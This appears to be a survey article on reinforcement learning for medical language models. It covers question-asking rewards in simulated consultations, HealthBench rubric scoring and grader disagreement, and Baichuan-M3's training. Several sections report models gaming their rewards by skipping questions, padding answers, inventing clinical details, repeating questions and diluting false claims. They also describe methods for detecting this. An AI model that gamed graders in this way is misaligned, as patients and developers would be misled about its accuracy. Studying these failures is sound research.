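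Yet the policy that maximises this same average asks nearly four questions, so stopping after one is not optimal under the formula. The problem is probably how the model learns. Asking a question always lowers the reward by 0.03, but the answer raises it only if the model uses that answer well, which a weak model often fails to do. During training, it is therefore easier to improve the reward by dropping the question than by learning to use the answer.

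When the model fails to ask a question, there is also no wrong step to correct. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why outcome rewards teach models to locate errors less well in multi-step agent tasks than in mathematics. Failures in those tasks often come from missing actions or insufficient evidence.

A similar split between the total reward and the quality of individual steps appears outside medicine. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed a model as it learned to write code over several turns. Its reward for whole tasks rose by 0.33, while the average score of its individual steps fell by 0.10. The model did get better at recovering from mistakes. After a mistake was deliberately inserted, the trained model chose the better next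 step about two-thirds of the time. This is useful when a program fails a test and the model can try again, but a model that misses a medical emergency may not be able to correct its mistake in time to help the patient.

Rewarding outcomes doesn't always shorten conversations. In *PCQC*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) turned exam cases into conversations and trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on whether its final answer was correct, with no penalty for asking questions. The model's questions per case rose from 1.5 to 2.3, and its accuracy from 49.5% to 58.7%. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the penalty for asking questions caused much of the shortening that Murphy and Saenz saw.

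### When asking pays too well

A developer could respond by rewarding the model more for asking questions. The experiment tested different sizes of this reward on the dose-adjustment task, with one training run at each size. The best policy for this task asks about 2.8 questions.

| Weight on uncertainty credit (*λ*) | Questions | Conversations with one question | Average reward | Reward, high clot risk |
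|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| 0 (outcome only) | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 |

A useful question in this task lowers the entropy by about 0.33. If the reward for lowering entropy has a weight of 0.03, the question earns 0.01, which is less than the 0.03 penalty for asking. At a weight of 0.1, the reward just offsets the penalty. At 0.2, the question earns 0.066, so asking increases the total reward during training even when no answer could change the treatment, and the model over-investigates.

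The last column shows that the models that asked the fewest questions did best on patients at high risk of a clot, so watching that group may not help fix the problem. Murphy and Saenz attribute this to aggressive treatment, because a model that leans towards the full dose will treat these patients correctly without identifying them. The setting that produced about the right number of questions also had a lower average reward than the untrained model. Even the best policy gains only 0.075 here over giving everyone the same treatment, so better questioning could help only a little. The evidence for uncertainty credit therefore comes mainly from acute diagnosis.

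Entropy can also rise when a question uncovers danger. Suppose an emergency has a 5% chance, for an entropy of 0.20. An alarming finding that raises the chance to 50% raises the entropy to 0.69, so the model loses credit for the question that revealed it. The model can regain that credit by asking more questions until the diagnosis is clear, but if it stops at 50%, it gets less credit than if it had never asked. Asking still lowers uncertainty on average across all patients, but the penalty falls on the rare cases that matter most.

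Other researchers have tried to reward better questions instead of more questions. In *Learning What Matters*, Li, Shung and Stadie used a language model to rate how important each fact in a patient's record was to the diagnosis. Rewarding a model for every fact it found made it collect more facts, including more irrelevant ones. The share of its findings that were decisive was the only significant predictor of a correct diagnosis. Weighting the reward by importance generally helped, but on pancreatitis, which has no single decisive finding, one of the two trained models scored 35%, the lowest of any model tested.

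PCQC gives each question its own credit. At each point in the conversation, the model proposes four questions, and a simulated patient answers all of them from the full case file. A separate model then estimates how much each answer supports the correct diagnosis, and questions that score above the average of the four get positive credit. Accuracy rose to 63.1% with 1.5 questions per case, compared with 58.7% and 2.3 questions for outcome rewards alone.

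### Training examples with emergencies missing

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples before starting RL. For the refill task, Murphy and Saenz used 800 example conversations that showed careful questioning. After this training, the model's reward on the seven high-risk test cases rose from 0.151 to 0.195, and it asked 2.8 questions per case. After outcome-only RL, it asked 1.3 questions per case. Average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but reward on the high-risk cases fell to 0.032, well below the original 0.151. With uncertainty credit, reward on these cases ended almost as low, at 0.043.

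Even so, every high-risk refill case counted as matched, because one good conversation out of 12 is enough. A real patient gets one conversation, but a model that handles an emergency correctly 20% of the time would pass this test 93% of the time.

The researchers also deliberately created a gap in the examples for acute diagnosis by removing emergencies. When they removed all of them, the model never chose emergency treatment, so RL had no successful attempt to reinforce. When they kept 30%, the model sometimes chose emergency treatment but usually handled emergencies badly. This problem wasn't visible in its average reward of 0.337, but its reward on the 14 high-risk cases in a larger test set was −0.285.

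RL with uncertainty credit raised the reward to 0.092, but the model matched only two of the 14 high-risk cases, down from all 14. With separate phases, the reward reached 0.040 and the model matched five of the high-risk cases, but its matches among low-risk patients fell from 92% to 16%. Both models made fewer terrible decisions in emergencies but found the right procedure less often.

The way GRPO calculates advantages could explain this. Suppose that in eight attempts at an emergency, one gathers the evidence and treats the patient (a reward of 0.83), four admit the patient after one question (0.17) and three send the patient home (−0.80, an invented value). The correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.64, and the four admissions get +0.49 each, or +1.96 in total. The update therefore pushes the model towards admission at least as hard as towards the right treatment. Emergencies are also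 scarce. If the training cases had the same mix as the larger test set, only about 20 of the 300 would have been high-risk.

### From the simulator to a clinic

The acute diagnosis results for outcome-only training and uncertainty credit come from three runs each. The other results come from single runs, so some differences may be due to chance. The model is small, and Google has since released a newer version, which Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues (2026) describe in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*. A stronger model might use the answers well enough to make asking questions worthwhile. Murphy and Saenz plan to repeat the main comparisons with a 27-billion-parameter version and have a clinician review conversations without knowing how each model was trained.

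The simulated patients are also far easier to question than real ones because they never misremember or give a vague answer. No clinical experts have checked the values assigned to each action. A different penalty for each question, or a heavier one for missing an emergency, could change how the methods compare.

Uncertainty credit has a more basic problem outside the simulator, because it requires knowing the probability of every hidden state after every answer. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) points out that nobody can calculate these probabilities directly in an open-ended consultation, and instead infers which information is worth seeking from the questions that human experts asked.

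## Physicians' scoring criteria as rewards: HealthBench

Outside a simulator like Murphy and Saenz's, most health questions have no answer that can be calculated. For example, many different explanations would help a woman who is nervous about starting insulin. Physicians can still write down what a good explanation should contain, and a language model can check replies against their list. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test that works this way, and within months researchers were using similar lists as rewards.

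### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the tested model to answer. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract up to 10 points. The 262 physicians who worked on it practise in 60 countries and wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated them from situations that physicians listed. GPT-4.1 judges separately whether an answer meets each criterion.

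The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, explains this with a simplified conversation. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes says her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The table gives the points for the example answer and two hypothetical ones.

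| Criterion | Points | Example answer | Short, accurate answer | Example answer plus an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | +7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Tells her to ask her clinician about doses | +4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
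| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 22/22 = 1.00 | 12/22 = 0.55 | 14/22 = 0.64 |

In HealthBench, an answer with an invented fact can outscore an accurate one that leaves two things out, because completeness can make up for a serious mistake. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, calls this compensatory scoring and uses a threshold instead. More of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness (39%) than accuracy (33%).

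OpenAI also released two subsets of HealthBench. Several physicians validated each of the 34 criteria in HealthBench Consensus, which cover critical behaviour such as recognising emergencies. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that models handled badly. When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on the full test and 32% on Hard.

These scores depend on the judge. When Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on 250 conversations, o3 scored 0.51 instead of 0.60. On Hard, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.21 instead of 0.02. The smaller sample may explain some of the change, but a jump that large suggests that scores from different judges aren't comparable.

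### How often physicians agree

OpenAI also had physicians grade answers, to test whether GPT-4.1 could replace them as a grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses these 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Much of that agreement could be due to chance. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.36. On a stricter measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, agreement ranged from 55% to 75% across types of conversation. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. But the comparison covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so it provides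 little evidence about agreement on the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

Agreeing with physicians also isn't the same as being right. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, looked at the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether an answer was factually accurate:

| | Both clinicians: accurate | Clinicians split | Both clinicians: inaccurate |
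|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

Kaul and Khurshid point out that there is no standard beyond clinicians' opinions for deciding who was right, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%. More worrying for training, the table also shows that GPT-4.1 passed an answer in 246 of the 451 cases (55%) where both clinicians found it inaccurate. As a source of rewards, it would have reinforced those answers.

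Most of the disagreement between physicians is unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Disagreement rose to 28.0% when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information. When the medicine itself was uncertain, it was 13.4%, about the same as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). This is compatible with the sepsis study, where physicians chose many different plans. Here they were grading somebody else's answer, and two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer acknowledges the uncertainty.

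### Answers that physicians wrote

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to HealthBench conversations. Answers written without AI help scored 0.13. Physicians given drafts from the September 2024 models scored 0.31, and those given drafts from the April 2025 models scored 0.48. The April drafts alone scored 0.49. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to these examples.

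The physicians' score of 0.13 probably reflects how they write more than what they know. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers were 200 to 500 words long. A physician who gives a worried patient two sentences of good advice will miss most of the criteria on a ten-item list. The low score is still informative if the list contains what patients need, but it doesn't show that physicians would make worse decisions.

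The comparison with drafts removes most of the difference in length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians improved the September 2024 drafts but not the April 2025 ones. The newer drafts may have needed little improvement. Physicians may also have made corrections that no criterion covered, which would not have changed the score.

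HealthBench Professional, a successor released in 2026, has 525 conversations based on clinicians' own work, such as discussing a patient's care or writing notes. Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* says that at least three physicians reviewed each rubric, and that OpenAI chose conversations that were hard for its own models. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, the best result at launch, though newer models have probably passed it. The model's 4.4-point lead by itself is far smaller than the gap on the original test. Two likely reasons are that the physicians had time and references, and that the conversations were chosen to be difficult.

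### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned lists of this kind into a training signal. Their reward is a weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

*r* = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

A reward based on scoring criteria is the same as the verifiable reward used in mathematics when the only criterion is "gives the correct answer". GPT-4o wrote an average of 7.5 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, working from reference answers. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a named pitfall 0.9.

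One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 mEq for full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has two essential criteria, which are applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq. Three important criteria are justifying the smaller dose, showing the calculation and using the patient's values. There is also one optional criterion and one pitfall, which is giving the full amount without warning of the risk. The criteria's weights add up to 5.3.

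An answer that recommends 150 mEq gets 1.0 for the dose and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, which is 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. An answer that works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq could get 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 each for the calculation and the patient's values, which is 2.4/5.3, or 0.45. If both were in the same group, GRPO would give the dangerous answer a higher advantage.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole list and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up weights. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

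| What the judge used to rate answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer to compare with brought the biggest improvement. Turning the reference answer into criteria added another four points. Criteria written by physicians did no better than those written by a model, which helps teams that can't recruit 262 physicians, but the reference answers still contained expert knowledge.

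In a separate comparison, removing the pitfall criteria from the rubric left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the weights raised it slightly. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to list. If so, the part of the rubric meant to prevent harm had little effect.

### Health-SCORE: criteria for more than one question

Criteria written for one question generally can't be reused for the next, so in *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) looked for criteria that recur. They took the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing up clinical notes, and used a program to group those with similar meanings. Experts then refined the groups into 29 general criteria, one of which is that an answer should not invent clinical information. For each new question, a language model rates how relevant the 29 are and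 keeps about 11 or 12. An answer's score is the number of good criteria it meets minus the number of bad ones it meets, divided by the number of criteria selected.

In one conversation, the user asks for a formatted note about a child with an ear infection. Before training, Qwen3-32B added examination findings that nobody had reported, including a bulging eardrum, and its note scored −0.25. The trained model included only the information provided, and its note scored 0.82.

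Selecting relevant criteria was essential. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on the health data tasks with selection and 0.051 with all 29 criteria at once. Training on criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question gave 0.321. Some of the general criteria are still oddly specific, such as one requiring the answer to "provide a combination therapy". The selected criteria also all count equally, so poor formatting lowers the score as much as missing a life-threatening condition does.

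Yang and colleagues scored the results with physicians' original criteria instead of their own 29, but the two sets overlap. The 29 seem to summarise the criteria for all 477 conversations in the health data, including those in the test. Better evidence comes from CSEDB, a Chinese test with separate expert criteria, where models trained with Health-SCORE also did best.

Adding the criteria to GPT-5's prompt, without training the model on them, raised its score for context awareness from 0.23 to 0.50, but its accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.69. A model can therefore score much higher on HealthBench by learning what the graders look for, without becoming much more accurate.

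In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed a different problem, the work of having a judge check every criterion during training. They trained a separate model to predict scores on several dimensions of quality. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained using these scores reached 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on HealthBench Hard, higher than o3's scores at launch.

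### Opinion, evidence and local practice

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how rubrics extend RL to tasks with no verifiable signal, which is the main argument for using them. Rubrics also put the scoring standard in writing. Anyone who thinks 8 points is too small a penalty for inventing facts can change the number, which is impossible with a scorer that learned its preferences from examples.

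Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that relying on expert opinion can build regional bias and individual habits into the criteria, and that HealthBench covers neglected tropical diseases poorly. They propose tying rewards to clinical guidelines, with more weight for stronger evidence, but they haven't tested the idea. *GAPS* (2025) generates criteria from guidelines automatically, and argues that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reason for their weights.

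Basing criteria on guidelines would make the source of each criterion easier to check, but following guidelines can lead to the wrong treatment. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure whose legs were swollen. Diltiazem was causing the swelling, and she was taking furosemide to treat it. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which worked. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide. A model trained on a reward based on guidelines could learn to make the same mistake.

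Switching to guidelines might also change less than the critics expect. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional already match a guideline or similar document, whereas doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in practice. Guidelines also don't settle which country's practice is right. For example, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tests models on 82 topics for which one publisher has separate American and international editions. Local versions of the test address this problem more directly, and clinicians have reviewed one for Japan, *JHealthBench-L* (2026).

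### Longer answers and missed errors

If each extra item in an answer can earn points and few things lose them, a model should learn to say more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training medical models with 4 billion parameters on additive rubrics. Their coverage of the criteria rose by 5 points, but the appropriateness of their answers, scored on physicians' criteria, fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Two other language models compared answers from before and after training without seeing any rubric. One preferred the earlier answers about two-thirds of the time, and the other nearly always did.

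A better judge doesn't solve this. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. Baichuan also found its M3 model, covered in the next section, exploiting rubrics. Most of this evidence compares one language model's judgments with another's, so it would be good for physicians to repeat the comparison.

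Health-SCORE shows that rubric training need not produce long answers. After training, its model's answers averaged 364 tokens (word fragments), down from 683, probably because one of its criteria penalises verbosity. HealthBench Professional instead adjusts scores for length, and LLM Reference, a site that tracks test scores, lists the adjusted score as the standard one. Yang and colleagues caution that a model can write short answers and still exploit the criteria, for example by using stock phrases that the judge scores highly.

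HealthBench scores can also miss dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose, and adjusting for length doesn't fix this. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had another model insert a single error, such as a wrong diagnosis or a missed drug interaction, into each of o3's answers to HealthBench questions. The score often stayed the same. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made almost no difference. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. This weakens OpenAI's comparison with edited drafts, because a physician could have removed a dangerous error from a draft without raising its score.

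The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact to check. Farrow and colleagues could catch more errors by adding criteria for them, but that requires knowing the errors in advance. Checking answers against retrieved medical sources caught some of the remaining errors. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers, so using them as penalties in training might punish good advice.

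### When the test is also the training target

HealthBench's conversations and criteria are public, so developers can train on them. Gunjal and colleagues kept the conversations they tested on out of training, but the same physicians' standards shaped both sets. GPT-4o-mini also graded answers in both training and their main test, so a model that had learned to write answers it scores highly would look better on the test too. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai's medical school, quoted in HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*, warned that AI grading "may hide errors shared by both model and grader".

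*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for this during training by scoring the model's answers to unfamiliar questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is exploiting the training judge, because mere generosity would shift every score by the same amount. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar gap. Before training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that an outside judge failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, the two judges disagreed in this way on nearly half.

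## Baichuan-M3 and its claim to outscore attending physicians

In January 2026 Baichuan released M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters. The company reports that M3 outscored experienced hospital doctors at questioning patients by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale. No other case links clinical rewards so directly to a claim of beating physicians. The technical report published in February, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), describes unusually openly how the model exploited its rewards, but it gives few details about the doctors in the comparison.

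### Simulated patients and generated criteria

M3 builds on an earlier model, M2, which Baichuan described in *Baichuan-M2* (2025). M2 started from Qwen2.5-32B, a general model, and went through three stages of RL. In the first, it answered questions that a rule could check. In the second, it answered open medical questions that a language model scored against a rubric, and in the third, it held conversations with simulated patients.

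Each simulated patient had a personality type, a social background, and a medical history based on de-identified records. An extrovert would ask about treatments, for example, and a patient short of money would resist expensive ones. Small language models playing these roles volunteered details the doctor hadn't asked for, contradicted their own records, and ended conversations too early or not at all. Baichuan therefore divided the work among three modules. One writes the patient's reply, another checks it against the record, and a third determines when the conversation is over.

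Because every conversation is different, physicians can't write the scoring criteria in advance. Baichuan's clinicians selected and weighted criteria that a language model had drafted, and the company then used them to train a rubric generator, which writes new criteria for any question or stretch of dialogue. On 100 cases, the generator's criteria matched the clinicians' 92.7% of the time. The test was lenient, because two criteria counted as a match if GPT-4.1 judged that they addressed the same dimension of quality.

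For M3, Baichuan simplified the simulated patients so that they mostly just answer the model's questions, because patients who took the initiative had disrupted consultations and made training unstable. In a quarter of the sessions, the model joins a consultation partway through, when the patient has interrupted with a question, often an anxious one about how serious the problem is. The model has to answer and then return to its own questions. These simulated patients probably tolerate a long interview better than real ones do.

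### From criteria to a reward

M3's rubrics have weights between −10 and +10, like HealthBench's, and a language model again checks each criterion. The reward is

*R* = (sum of the weights of the criteria met + total size of the negative weights) / (total size of all the weights)

Suppose a rubric gives +8 for recognising a possible heart attack, +5 for explaining what will happen at the hospital, and −7 for recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. The absolute values of the weights add up to 20.

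| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both positive criteria, no error | (8 + 5 + 7) / 20 | 1.00 |
| Recognises the heart attack only, no error | (8 + 7) / 20 | 0.75 |
| Meets both positive criteria, recommends the drug | (8 + 5 − 7 + 7) / 20 | 0.65 |
| Explains the hospital visit only, no error | (5 + 7) / 20 | 0.60 |
| Meets neither, no error | 7 / 20 | 0.35 |
| Meets neither, recommends the drug | (−7 + 7) / 20 | 0.00 |

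Adding 7 to the numerator keeps the reward between 0 and 1 without changing how the answers rank. As on HealthBench, good points elsewhere in an answer can therefore make up for a dangerous mistake.

The judge also made mistakes with negative criteria, which describe bad behaviour. When asked whether an answer met one of these criteria, it often assessed whether the answer was good instead. M2's developers fixed this by writing separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

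### Criteria that change during training

Rubric training pushed M2 toward exhaustive answers. To shorten them, Baichuan added a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length. If length is measured in tokens, a 400-token answer earns an extra 0.2 and a 1,600-token answer earns 0.1. The bonus applies only when at least about four-fifths of the answers to a question pass a quality threshold, and the lowest-scoring fifth never get it. On a sample of HealthBench questions, M2's answers became shorter while its scores kept rising.

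The bonus did not solve the problem. *Baichuan-M3* later described this kind of training as "highly susceptible" to reward hacking. The model wrote at length, fell back on defensive templates, and invented clinical details. Baichuan blames rubrics based only on the question, which are predictable enough for a model to learn what scores well.

M3's training uses a core set of such criteria and adds others based on the model's own answers. A language model examines high-scoring answers that have hidden flaws and drafts criteria to catch them. Medical experts then review the drafts. A new criterion takes effect only if M3 violates it often, and Baichuan retires it once violations have almost stopped. For example, if M3 began ending every answer with the same list of warnings, a new criterion could subtract points for warnings that don't apply to the patient.

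This probably makes the rubric harder to exploit, and reviewing criteria takes experts less time than writing them. But it can only correct flaws that a person or the language model has noticed. Baichuan reports ablations, which compare training with and without a single component, for its two other main defences but not for this one.

### Penalising one turn instead of the whole dialogue

M3's consultation training has four stages: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and only work that scores above a threshold goes on to the next stage. A badly taken history therefore doesn't spoil the training in diagnosis, but the model gets less practice at working from a poor history.

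Training M3 to ask questions led to its own form of reward hacking. Under ordinary GRPO, which scored the whole dialogue, M3's rubric score rose steadily, but so did the number of redundant questions. An extra question might satisfy another criterion and carried no penalty. Baichuan tried lowering the reward of any dialogue with repetition. This reduced the repetition but made the conversations disjointed, presumably because the sensible questions in those dialogues lost reward too.

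Baichuan's solution was an algorithm called SPAR (step-penalized advantage with relative baseline), which penalises only the faulty turn. A checker gives each turn a factor of 1 if it finds no fault, about 0.9 for a small one such as stiff phrasing, and about 0.1 for a serious one such as repeating a question. If a turn has several faults, only the worst counts. The turn's advantage is

*A*(turn) = (factor × dialogue's reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

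The mean and standard deviation come from the dialogues' rewards before any penalties. If four dialogues with the same patient earn 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1. In one of the better dialogues, a normal turn gets (0.8 − 0.7)/0.1, or +1. For a turn that repeats a question, the penalty lowers the reward to 0.08, so the turn gets −6.2. The update discourages the repeated question and still reinforces the rest of the conversation.

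A stiffly phrased turn in the same dialogue scores 0.72 and gets +0.2, so the update still slightly reinforces it at this point. Later in training, the dialogues become more alike. If they score 0.72, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.68, the standard deviation is only 0.02, and a stiff turn in one of the better dialogues gets −2.6. The model therefore corrects serious faults first and small ones later, without a preset schedule.

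In the ablation, SPAR greatly reduced repetition and kept the conversations coherent. GPT-5 rated both qualities on a three-point scale, so it would be useful to know whether physicians agree. SPAR works best on faults that are visible in a single turn. If the model never asks about a dangerous symptom, there may be no faulty turn to penalise, and the omission lowers only the reward for the whole dialogue. Murphy and Saenz's models often made this kind of omission.

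### Checking the facts

Because rubrics can reward answers that contain false statements, M3's training included a second scorer, the fact verifier. A model with 8 billion parameters splits each answer into separate claims. A search agent then looks for evidence in clinical guidelines and similar sources, and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. GPT-5 was too slow to do this extraction during training. The smaller model finds 73% of the claims that GPT-5 finds, and the rest go unchecked.

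The simplest reward would subtract the share of claims that are wrong, but Baichuan describes two ways to exploit it. The model can pad its answer with true but trivial claims. If two claims out of ten are false, adding ten of these cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. The model can also write short, cautious answers that contain little to get wrong.

To prevent dilution, M3's reward groups claims with similar meanings and counts each group once. It also weights each claim by how closely it resembles a sentence in the answer, which is meant to give central claims more weight. But a trivial fact stated in its own sentence closely resembles that sentence, so it may also get a high weight. A model could therefore still dilute its errors by adding many different trivial facts.

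The verifier may also miss dosing errors. To save time, it reuses earlier verdicts on similar claims, and Baichuan acknowledges that it may treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. The company relies on the grouping and weighting to correct this, but these also depend on similarity. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics can miss dosing errors too, so they may not catch what the verifier misses.

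To prevent excessive caution, Baichuan made the fact penalty depend on the rubric reward:

*R*(total) = *R*(rubric) + *λ* × *R*(fact)

*R*(fact) runs from 0, when every claim is supported, to −1, when none is. The gate *λ* is close to 0 when the rubric reward is 0.75 or lower, 0.5 when it is 0.85, and close to 1 when it is 0.95 or higher. The penalty for false claims therefore stays small until the model has learned to give good answers. In the heart attack example, the answer that scored 0.75 would lose almost no reward even if every claim in it were false.

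The gate can also favour the worse of two answers. Suppose two answers have rubric rewards of 0.80 and 0.90, and a fifth of the claims in each are unsupported. Their totals are about 0.78 and 0.72, so the answer with the lower rubric reward scores higher. When only a twentieth of the claims are unsupported, the totals are 0.80 and 0.85, and the better answer scores higher. The problem should therefore fade as the model becomes more accurate.

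The fact reward has the most convincing ablation. In the table, the weighted error rate counts a refuted claim as one error and an uncertain claim as half an error.

| Model | HealthBench | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| M3 without the fact reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
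| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The fact reward roughly halved the errors and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty without the gate reduced errors about as much, but the HealthBench score fell sharply. The test uses a more careful version of the fact verifier from training, so M3 may do somewhat better on it than it would on an unrelated test. Baichuan advertises a lower hallucination rate for M3 than for GPT-5.2. That lead comes entirely from M3 having fewer uncertain claims, since it had slightly more refuted ones.

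Baichuan also compared M3's statements with the information that appeared to be stored in the model. The fact reward mainly reduced false claims that contradicted this information. It did little to correct errors in the information itself. Correcting those would require better training data or a way to look things up.

Baichuan first trained separate expert models for questioning patients and for giving health advice. It then trained a single model to imitate them and finished with more RL on a mixture of tasks.

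### ScanBench and the missing details about the doctors

The comparison with physicians comes from ScanBench, a benchmark that Baichuan built itself. It has 303 cases from 12 hospital departments, and more than a third of the cases are from general practice. The format resembles an OSCE, the exam in which medical students move between stations and see actors playing patients. The model questions a simulated patient at the first station, chooses among 38 types of medical test at the second, and gives a diagnosis at the third.

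The first station's checklists average 29 items per case, 8,857 in total, and GPT-4.1 judges how many of them the questioning covered. About half the items are marked as critical for making the diagnosis or ruling out a danger. The safety stratification part of the score measures how well the questions identify red flags and other serious risks. Neurohive's news article *Baichuan-M3* gives the overall scores of the physicians and GPT-5.2-High.

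| | M3 | Best other model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning overall | 74.9 | 62.5 (GPT-5.2-High) | 54.6 |
| Safety stratification | 75.8 | 48.3 (Qwen3-235B) | 40.1 |

M3 also came first in choosing tests (72.1) and in diagnosis (74.4).

The physicians were attending doctors from China's top grade of hospital, each with at least five years of clinical experience. Baichuan does not report how many took part, so readers cannot estimate how much the average might have shifted with a different group.

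The test conditions are just as unclear. Baichuan does not report how many cases each doctor handled, whether the cases matched the doctor's specialty, or whether there was a time limit. A haematologist questioning a gynaecology patient would probably not think to ask everything a gynaecologist would. It is also unclear whether the doctors typed their questions and whether they knew that a checklist would determine their scores. A doctor who knows about the checklist will keep asking questions past the point where a doctor trying only to reach a diagnosis would stop.

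### Skill, or thoroughness of the trained kind

If the score were a simple share of the checklist, M3 would have covered about 22 of the 29 items in an average case, and the physicians about 16. Covering more items helps if the extra ones could change the diagnosis or reveal a danger, but is less useful when the doctor already has enough information to act. Skipping questions can be a sign of premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early, but experienced doctors also skip questions because they know which answers matter.

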